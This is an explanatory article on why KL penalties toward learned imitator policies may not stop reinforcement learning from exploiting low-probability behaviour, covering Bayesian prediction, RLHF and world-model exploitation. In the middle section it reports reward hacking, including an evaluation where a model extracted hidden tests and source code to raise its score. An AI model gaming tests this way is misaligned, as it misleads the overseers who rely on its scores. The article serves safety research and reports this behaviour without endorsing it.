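# How uncertainty in learned models lets reinforcement learning exploit low-probability behaviour

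## Learned models, uncertainty and the optimiser

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting the program to score higher next time. Developers of language models use it to turn a network that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Because a program can score highly while behaving badly, developers commonly add a penalty for deviating from a second model that predicts what people would have written or done.

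Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argued that this restraint can fail. A model that predicts people from a finite record of their behaviour cannot rule out everything they would refuse to do, so it gives some probability to acts they would never perform. A strong enough training procedure can exploit that probability. The paper appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Following its argument requires a few terms each from reinforcement learning, Bayesian statistics and information theory.

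### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

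A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps in it. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in a given state, and the environment's dynamics $p$ give the probability of each next state after the agent acts. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied by one factor from $\pi$ and one from $p$ for every step.

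Training can change $\pi$ but not $p$, which in the thermostat's case is the physics of a heated room. The optimiser is the procedure that searches for a policy with high expected reward over the whole horizon, often discounting later rewards.

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) applies this scheme to language models by treating the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and the model as the policy. One can also treat each token (a word or part of one) as an action. Cohen and colleagues use the most general version, a single unbroken sequence of actions and observations that lasts for the agent's whole lifetime.

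### Two things a system can learn

Suppose a caretaker worked the heater by hand before the thermostat was installed, and someone logged the temperatures and her actions. A program could learn two different things from this log.

It could learn how fast the room warms with the heater on and cools with it off. It would then have a world model, a learned substitute for $p$ that predicts what follows an action. An optimiser can practise in the model instead of in the room, but this risks model exploitation, where the optimiser finds a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong.

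The program could instead learn to predict what the caretaker would do next. It would then be an imitator, a learned substitute for somebody's policy that contains no model of the room's physics. An imitator can predict very well whether the caretaker will touch the switch and still be very bad at predicting whether the room will be warm by morning.

The trusted policy is the caretaker's own behaviour. Cohen and colleagues ask only that the demonstrators avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, so the caretaker may be a mediocre judge of temperature as long as she does not burn the building down. The base policy is the policy the optimiser is penalised for leaving. Ideally it would be the trusted policy, but nobody has the caretaker's behaviour as a function that returns probabilities. They have only the log, so in practice the base policy is an imitator. A language model before reinforcement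 learning is also an imitator, since it is trained to predict text from examples, most of it originally written by people.

### Ignorance, chance and the Bayesian mixture

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and data could reduce it. For example, a host might think there is a 5% chance that a dinner guest they have never met doesn't eat meat. Calling the guest would move that probability to nearly 0 or nearly 1. A fair twenty-sided die also has a 5% chance of landing on one, but that uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, so no amount of study will help predict the next roll. Most real predictions contain some of each kind of uncertainty, and the 5% figure alone doesn't show how much of each.

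A Bayesian mixture is the textbook way to predict under both. It starts with a collection of hypotheses, each of which is a complete rule for predicting what comes next, and gives each a prior weight. The weights sum to 1. When data arrive, the procedure multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales so that the weights sum to 1 again. The results are the posterior weights. To predict the next event, it averages the hypotheses' predictions using those weights. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, with $\nu$ for a hypothesis, $w$ for its weight and $x_{<t}$ for everything observed so far,

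$$\xi(x \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid x_{<t})\,\nu(x \mid x_{<t}), \qquad w(\nu \mid x_{<t}) \propto w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{<t}).$$

The quantity $\xi(x \mid x_{<t})$ is the posterior predictive probability of $x$.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about whether the caretaker leaves the heater running overnight: "never", under which the probability is 0 every night, and "careless", under which it happens at random with probability 0.1 each night. If each hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.5, then before any data the mixture probability that the heater is left on tonight is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, or 5%.

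The log now covers ten nights, all with the heater off. The probability of that record is 1 under "never" and $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.349, under "careless". After rescaling, the posterior weights are about 0.741 for "never" and 0.259 for "careless". The posterior predictive probability that the heater is on during the eleventh night is $0.259 \times 0.1$, or about 2.6%. Fifty nights with the heater off would lower it to about 0.05%, but no number of them would lower it to zero.

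Suppose the caretaker would never leave the heater on. The 2.6% then comes entirely from ignorance. It is still the correct answer given the two hypotheses, their prior weights and ten nights of data. A prediction of 0 would require information that the predictor could not have had.

Nobody builds a large language model as an explicit mixture of this kind, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They base the comparison on the training objective, because a language model learns by minimising a measure of its distance from the process that generated its data, which is also the right aim from a Bayesian point of view. How well the comparison holds for real systems is an empirical question.

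### The distance between two policies

That measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the expected log ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to what the first one does:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Suppose policy $P$ leaves the heater on overnight half the time, and policy $Q$ does so one night in ten. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51 nats. Nats are the units that result from using natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.72, just as one bit corresponds to a factor of 2.

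Cohen and colleagues suggest interpreting the KL divergence as evidence. Suppose $P$ is controlling the heater, but an observer doesn't know which of the two policies is in control. The KL divergence is the amount of evidence for $P$ that the observer should expect to gather. At 0.51 nats a night, that is about 5.1 nats after ten nights, enough to move the observer from even odds to about 165 to 1. The divergence over a long run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so it can be totalled over an episode or a lifetime. A KL budget is an upper limit on that total.

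Swapping the two policies changes the divergence to about 0.37 nats for $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. The difference is small here but can be very large, because the divergence is an average over what the first policy does. An action that the first policy never takes adds nothing to the sum, whatever probability the second policy gives it, but the divergence is infinite if the first policy sometimes takes an action that the second never takes.

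The imitator described earlier gives a 2.6% probability to leaving the heater running, which the caretaker never does. The divergence from caretaker to imitator is $\ln(1/0.974)$, about 0.026 nats, which makes the imitator look excellent, but the divergence from imitator to caretaker is infinite. If the imitator is the base policy and an optimiser proposes an exact copy of it, the proposed policy's divergence from the base policy is zero, the best possible score, while its divergence from the caretaker is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove the general result with a two-action example of the same form. The proposed policy's divergence from the trusted policy can be infinite even when both policies' divergences from the base policy are arbitrarily small.

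Lambert shows that fitting a model to a fixed set of examples minimises the divergence from the source of the examples to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\|\text{imitator})$. The penalty in reinforcement learning measures the divergence from the new policy to the base policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\|\text{imitator})$. A developer can therefore keep both divergences small without knowing whether $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\|\text{trusted})$, the one that bears on safety, is also small.

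An infinite divergence is not necessarily a disaster. A policy that copied the imitator would leave the heater on about one night in forty. Whether an optimiser can raise that rate much, and what penalty it would incur, is a separate question.

### Why developers penalise departures from a base policy

The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give a score to any response. The optimiser then adjusts the language model to score well. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $r$ for the learned score, the usual objective is

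$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering it lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes token-by-token implementations, in which the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, while each token has its own share of the penalty. That share is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the new policy's probability for the token to the base policy's.

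That textbook justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) lists another motive, preserving linguistic competence, alongside preventing reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task). *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) credits a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues with the idea that the penalty guards against nonsensical output. Lambert points out that RLHF begins with a capable model, so drifting away from it could lose a good deal. He also reports an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which divergence from the starting model correlated strongly with how much a model had forgotten of its earlier tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$). For all these motives, the base policy only has to be better than whatever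 unrestrained optimisation would find, even if it is not safe in every respect.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. A response with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Here lies the appeal of KL divergence as a safety measure, and Cohen and colleagues grant it in full: an outcome that is impossible under the base policy remains impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a charge for raising the probability of responses that the reference policy treated as unlikely. But a charge is not a prohibition.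 If the base probability is tiny and positive, the formula gives the reward something to multiply.

It is hard to establish how common the penalty is today. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were subject to one. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, calls it the most common change to the objective in RLHF. He also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders mostly cannot check whether the newest systems use it.

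### The reward is a proxy

Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", meaning that it stands in for what the designers want but does not fully capture it. If the reward were exactly right, the highest-scoring policy would be the best one, and there would be no need to constrain the optimiser.

Near-maximal reward is some evidence of bad behaviour, as the thermostat example shows. In a real building the reward would come from a thermometer, and an agent with a few more actions available could put a warm lamp beside the thermometer and let the room freeze. An agent that scores moderately well is probably heating the room, but one that scores perfectly every hour of every winter may well be using the lamp to warm the thermometer instead.

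Cohen and colleagues cite real cases, including a simulated humanoid whose reward for walking produced a bizarre gait, and social media systems that raised click rates but affected users in ways their designers had not intended. They also cite a theoretical result from 2020, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that when resources are limited, optimising for only some of the features people care about can do unlimited damage, as measured by the features left out. Such results hold in particular formal settings, and nobody has shown that maximising an imperfect reward is always ruinous. The argument requires only that, for some agents in some settings, near-maximal reward is unacceptable and the penalty is meant to prevent it.

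A case from June 2026 shows how far a score can differ from what it is meant to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

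The model cheated, and at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts as cheating any gain in score that comes from exploiting bugs in the test environment or from strategies the task disallows. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

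| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The score with cheating counted as success was more than twenty times the score under the usual rule, for the same runs. METR does not regard any of these measurements as robust. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

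The case supports only the argument's premise about proxies. METR did not study how the training produced this behaviour or whether a base policy had restrained it, and it adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The rate of cheating also varies widely between models. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan later compared models and found reward hacking in 0.8% of tests for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and in 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

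A developer who distrusts the reward has to put some trust in the base policy instead. If that policy is an imitator, it assigns some probability to acts that the trusted people would never perform but that the data haven't ruled out, like the caretaker's 2.6%. What can an optimiser do with probability that is there only because the imitator is ignorant?

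## Exploiting errors in a learned model of the world

Engineers encountered a similar problem, called model exploitation, years earlier with world models, the other kind of learned model. In model exploitation the optimiser benefits from false predictions, whereas the imitator's 2.6% was the correct figure for a predictor with ten nights of data.

### How a wide search finds the errors

Suppose a program learns the physics of the heated room from the caretaker's log. It fits its world model by adjusting it to make the temperatures she recorded as probable as possible. She mostly ran the heater for an hour or two on cold mornings, so the log holds plenty of evidence about days like that. The fitted model will also predict what happens if the heater switches on and off every four minutes, but nothing in the log constrains that prediction, so it could be far from the truth.

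The optimiser tries schedules in the model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the caretaker's own schedule gives 14 comfortable hours a day, and the model predicts this correctly. A hundred unfamiliar schedules would each actually give 10 hours, but the model's predictions for them contain independent, normally distributed errors, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The highest of the hundred predictions averages about 15 hours and exceeds 14 about nine times in ten. When it exceeds 14, the optimiser picks an unfamiliar schedule, and the room is comfortable for 10 hours instead of 14.

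A wider search makes this worse. With 10,000 unfamiliar schedules, the highest predicted value is nearly 18 hours on average, but the schedule still delivers 10. This can happen even with an unbiased model, because the optimiser passes over schedules whose predictions are too low, so those errors have no effect, but may well choose one whose prediction is too high.

Planning over many steps makes the model's errors worse. The model predicts the temperature at noon from its own prediction for eleven o'clock, so a small early error can push the simulated room into conditions the log doesn't cover, where later errors are larger.

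An agent acting in the real room would soon get evidence of the mistake, because the predicted reward would not arrive, and the new data could correct the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns entirely from a fixed dataset, so it gets no new data to correct the model.

The name for this failure, "model exploitation", is fairly recent, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds no single origin for it. Related terms such as "model bias" and "compounding error" were in use by 2011, when Deisenroth and Rasmussen published PILCO, a method that learns a model of a system's dynamics from data and trains a controller on trajectories sampled from that model. These ideas came from control theory, where Schneider had already used the word "exploit" in a 1996 paper on safe control. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues described policies as exploiting regions where scarce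 data leave a learned model uncertain. The full term became established after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber the same year and by Janner and colleagues in 2019.

### A controller trained inside a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a game-playing program entirely inside a learned imitation of the game, then tested it in the real one. The game was Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). A program solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 consecutive runs.

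They first recorded 10,000 runs of a player that moved at random. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die, given the player's action. The second network could then stand in for the game. The controller, which chose the moves, had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, and an evolutionary search tuned them for the longest survival in this simulated game.

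In early trials, the controller found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting in some runs. It could also sometimes move so that a fireball vanished as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the tricks to the controller reaching situations far from the training data, where the model was wrong. They also note that the controller could read the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes the next frame, as if a player could see the game engine's memory.

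The predictive network gives a distribution over possible next frames, made of several separate components, and the imitation game draws each frame from it. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each in the real game 100 times. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the spread:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
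|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers came close to the maximum score in the learned game but did slightly worse than a randomly moving player in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, however, the monsters never shot, whatever the player did, because the model could not switch from the component of its distribution without fireballs to the one with them. This is not a clean case of exploitation, because nearly any policy would have scored well and the optimiser had no need to search for an error. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, since the controller had to find the particular movements that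 triggered the error.

Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made exploits harder to find, presumably because movements that extinguished one fireball no longer reliably extinguished the next. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one. At 1.30, the learned game was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results in the real game also varied less.

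Finding the best temperature required testing the controllers in the real game. Their scores in the learned game fell steadily from 2,086 to 732, so those scores alone could not identify the fourth controller as the one to use.

### When two models rank policies differently

A world model can be wrong about every number and still do no harm, provided it puts the policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on this idea. Write $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under the transition model $\mathcal T$, meaning the expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Two transition models $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

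$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

If $\mathcal T$ is reality and $\mathcal T'$ is the learned model, the policy that scores higher in the model is actually worse. For example, the caretaker's heating schedule scores 14 hours both in reality and in the model, while the unfamiliar schedule scores 10 hours in reality but 15 in the model.

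The paper's main result is that such a reversal nearly always exists. The result excludes trivial models, under which all policies have the same value, and equivalent pairs of models, which rank all policies identically. Every other pair is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy and all the policies close enough to it, so the action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction. A short list of fixed policies does not contain an open set.

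The proof considers small changes to a policy. Suppose some change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other. Then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. To rule this out, the direction of steepest improvement must be the same under both models at every policy where both have one. The paper shows that the models then rank all policies the same way and are therefore equivalent.

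The result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed positive margin of the best, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the reversals are not limited to bad policies that nobody would train.

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for rewards. Under much the same conditions, a proxy reward and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They also showed that for any finite list of policies, apart from certain degenerate cases, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee does not hold for world models. Its counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible world model ranks the three policies on the list correctly.

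This theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies might differ in value by a millionth, and the optimiser might never encounter either. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice, and then examines when large ones are impossible.

### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

For this the paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. The size of the model's error is $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, after any action in any state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count for much. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$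 can occur, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If a model's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, then $\delta = 0.01$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the square root is $\sqrt{0 + 400} = 20$, and the safe horizon is $(2+20)/2 = 11$ steps. A policy can earn at most 11 over that horizon, so the tolerance is about 9% of the maximum.

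The derivation is short. Write $h$ for the effective horizon. A known result, the simulation lemma, in a sharper form that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, limits how much the value of any single policy can change between the two models:

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

With $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is $11 - 11/1.1 = 1$. Now suppose one policy leads another by more than $\varepsilon$ under the first model and trails it by more than $\varepsilon$ under the second. Its lead then changes by more than $2\varepsilon$ between the models. Each policy can contribute at most $B$ to that change, so such a reversal is possible only if $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

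A two-state example shows that the bound cannot be improved. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a pit, where it stays forever and earns nothing. In reality, the left button is safe and the right button drops the agent into the pit with probability 0.01 per press. The learned model swaps the two buttons. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing left is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the model, and these values are swapped for always pressing right. Pressing right is therefore better by exactly 1 in the model and worse by exactly 1 in reality. At any longer horizon, these differences would exceed the tolerance.

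The safe horizon grows only with roughly the square root of the model's accuracy, so reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it from 11 steps to 101. If a developer keeps the error at 0.01 but plans with an effective horizon of 100, which corresponds to a common discount factor of 0.99, the same formula allows reversals of almost 50 out of a possible 100.

These are worst cases, and the damage in a given case depends heavily on where the errors fall. The paper compares two exploitable pairs of models in a three-state problem with an effective horizon of 10. The largest reversal was 0.66 for the pair with an error of 0.81, but 4.35 for the pair with a smaller error of 0.64. The guarantee's upper limits on the reversal were about 8.8 and 8.5, respectively.

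The paper lists three limits to its results. The results cover only problems with finitely many states and actions. The basic definition treats any reversal, however slight, as exploitation. And nobody knows a simple condition that separates safe from unsafe models when the list of policies is finite. In practice, $\delta$ is also usually impossible to measure, because it compares the model with reality in the worst state and after the worst action, including states and actions for which the developer has no data.

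### What the usual defences assume

The simplest defence is to simulate only a few steps at a time. This assumes that the model is accurate over those steps and that the agent has another way to judge the situation they lead to.

Spieler and Behnke (2026) studied a planner of this kind in *Dream-MPC*. At each step, it takes a few candidate action sequences from a learned policy and adjusts each one to raise its predicted return. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and plans again. They compared predicted and actual returns for a version that looked 15 steps ahead and had no penalty for uncertainty. The gaps were small, so the policy may not have been exploiting the model much. They suggest that the horizon was short enough to limit exploitation, and that replanning at every step may have helped to correct errors.

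This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. It also doesn't test the safe horizon, because 15 steps was the length of each simulated sequence, while that version's effective horizon was 100.

A short simulation also needs an estimate of what happens after it ends. Planners such as this one use a learned value function, which predicts all the later reward from a given state and can also be wrong. Spieler and Behnke examined this in TD-MPC2, one of the systems they built their planner into, on a task where a simulated dog has to run. TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. Shortening the simulation therefore moves some of the risk from the world model to the value function.

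A second defence is to try to detect where the model is unreliable. The developer trains an ensemble, several copies of the model that start from different random settings. The copies' predictions should agree where the data are sufficient to determine the answer and differ where they aren't, so disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This assumes that the copies won't all make the same mistake, but they may well do so if they share an architecture and a gap in their data.

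On the dog task, Spieler and Behnke measured disagreement among an ensemble of five value networks. Episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns (rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on how the agent chose its actions). Disagreement correlated less strongly with the error in the value estimates (between 0.46 and 0.68), so it is a useful warning, but many errors occur with little disagreement.

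Two methods from 2020 use the model's uncertainty to restrict the optimiser. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, lowers the predicted return wherever the model is uncertain, so the optimiser chooses an uncertain plan over a familiar one only if its predicted return before this reduction is much higher. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, sends the simulated agent into an absorbing state, which it can never leave, once uncertainty passes a threshold. Both rely on the uncertainty estimate being high wherever the model is badly wrong. Someone also has to choose the size of the penalty or the threshold, and an overly cautious choice rules out good policies just because they are unfamiliar.

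The same uncertainty penalty can improve performance on one task and severely reduce it on another. When Spieler and Behnke added a penalty to TD-MPC2's own planner at test time, its average return fell from 5,037 to 399 on a task in which a humanoid robot reaches for a point. With BMPC, a related system, the same penalty raised the return on a balancing task from 489 to 778 but cut the return on the reaching task from 4,125 to 2,279. Their penalty measures disagreement between value estimates, not between predictions of the next state, so these figures don't show how well MOPO itself works.

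PILCO addressed this problem by building uncertainty into the model with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber judged that this helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, and that Gaussian processes are hard to scale to inputs such as video.

An agent that can safely act in the real world can instead seek out the regions where its model is uncertain. The older algorithms E³ and R-Max do this to gather the data the agent lacks. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber likewise recommend alternating between practice in the model and new experience in the environment. These methods assume that the agent can make real mistakes without serious harm, as in a video game, but this is often untrue in a car or a hospital.

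### Repairing the model with human judgements

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), who also worked on the paper about reversed rankings, object in *RENEW* that the cautious methods lose much of a world model's appeal, which is its ability to go beyond the recorded data. They propose correcting the model where it is wrong, without collecting new demonstrations. Almost anybody can see that a simulated car should not have passed through a wall, even though few people can demonstrate how to drive near the limit of control.

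The method shows a person two simulated segments and asks which is more realistic. If $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to the state changes in segment $\sigma$, the method treats the probability that the person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ as

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\ell_\theta(\sigma^1)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)\big)}.$$

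Training then adjusts the world model to make the person's answers as probable as possible, which raises the probability of the segments they found realistic. RLHF fits its reward model with the same formula, with a learned score in place of $\ell_\theta$. The wording of the question matters because an agent that teleports through a maze wall reaches the exit sooner, so a person asked to judge success at the task might prefer that segment and reinforce the error.

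Such questions teach a model slowly when they are asked at random. Training a model from scratch took around a million answers to reach an accuracy comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW concentrates the questions where the predictions of an ensemble of three models differ most. The experiments started with models pretrained on small mazes and allowed 1,600 answers. In 10 × 10 mazes, the share of transitions predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% with RENEW and to 93.2% with evenly spread questions. In 20 × 20 mazes, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with evenly spread questions. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread questions made the pretrained model worse, while the same number of targeted questions improved it.

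The advantage did not hold on two control tasks with continuous states. There, evenly spread questions did better when each question compared two candidates, the setting that had worked best in the grid puzzles. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute this partly to ensemble disagreement tracking error less reliably in continuous spaces. This is a problem for any defence that relies on ensemble disagreement.

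A program that knew the true dynamics answered all of these questions and chose the better segment every time, whereas human judges would make mistakes. The experiments measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not how well a policy trained in it really performs. A maze model that is right 97.2% of the time still gets about one transition in 36 wrong, and nobody has yet run an optimiser in the repaired mazes to see whether it finds these errors.

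## Why an imitator gives probability to acts its subject would never perform

The caretaker's 2.6% came from a mixture of only two hypotheses, in which a careless caretaker left the heater on one night in ten. Fifty clean nights were almost enough to rule out that kind of carelessness. A real imitator would not know the rate in advance, and would need far more data to tell a caretaker who slips one night in ten thousand from one who never does.

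### Ten thousand clean nights

The French mathematician Laplace solved this problem for a predictor that starts with every rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out the calculation. If the caretaker leaves the heater on with probability $\theta$ each night, the probability of $n$ clean nights is $(1-\theta)^n$. Averaging this over all rates gives $1/(n+1)$, and the same average for $n+1$ clean nights is $1/(n+2)$. The probability of a lapse after $n$ clean nights is therefore

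$$P(\text{on}\mid n \text{ clean nights}) = 1-\frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the probability that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

After 10,000 nights without a lapse, the imitator gives a lapse on the next night a probability of 1 in 10,002. A policy that is certain to leave the heater on that night therefore diverges from the imitator by 9.2 nats. With a log ten times as long, the divergence is 11.5 nats, and each further tenfold increase adds 2.3.

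Predicting zero instead would be a mistake. Imagine a billion caretakers whose nightly chances of leaving the heater on are spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 100,000 of them would turn it off on each of the first 10,000 nights, and about ten of those would leave it on the next night. Nothing in the logs distinguishes those ten from the rest. A calibrated predictor, whose probabilities match how often things happen, therefore has to give each of the 100,000 a probability of about 1 in 10,000 of leaving the heater on that night, including any who would never do it.

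The exact figure depends on the prior. With Laplace's even spread, no record can confirm that the caretaker *never* leaves the heater on, because any single rate has a prior probability of zero. Hutter considers a prior that puts half its weight on "never" and spreads the other half evenly. The probability of a lapse then falls to $1/(n+2)^2$, about 1 in 100 million after 10,000 nights. This doubles the protection to 18.4 nats, but the protection still grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Haldane's prior sets the predicted probability equal to the observed frequency, so a single clean night would make the predictor certain that the next night will be clean too. Hutter calls such predictions "unacceptably overconfident".

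People also do things for the first time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses Good's 1953 estimate of the share of future observations that will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the share of past observations whose kind occurred exactly once. If 300 of the 10,000 entries in the caretaker's log record something she did only once, about 3% of future entries should record something new. The imitator has to spread that 3% over acts missing from the log, but the log doesn't show which of them she will eventually perform and which she never would.

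*Innovation* (2026) proves a similar result for statements of fact. If some true statements are missing from the training data, a calibrated model must give positive probability to at least one statement it has not seen. Under further assumptions, the paper shows that a fixed fraction of the probability on unseen statements very likely falls on false ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated. Someone who knew the caretaker well could rule out many of these acts and still be calibrated, but the log alone doesn't contain that knowledge.

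### When the situation is new

Laplace's rule assumes that one rate applies to every night. Suppose instead that the imitator considers two hypotheses. The first, "careful", is that the caretaker turns the heater off every night. The second, "careful until a power cut", is that she turns it off every night until the building's first power cut and leaves it on every night afterwards. Because the second hypothesis is odd, the imitator starts by giving it a thousandth of the weight of the first.

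There has been no power cut in 10,000 nights. Both hypotheses gave probability 1 to everything in the log, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. With $\nu$ for "careful" and $\nu'$ for the odd hypothesis,

$$\frac{w(\nu'\mid x_{<t})}{w(\nu\mid x_{<t})} = \frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)}\cdot\frac{\nu'(x_{<t})}{\nu(x_{<t})} = \frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

On the night of the first power cut, the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 1,001 to the heater being left on, however many nights without a power cut came before. The protection therefore stays at 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues base their argument on such pairs of hypotheses, but theirs are computer programs, and the ratio of the weights depends on how much longer the odd program is.

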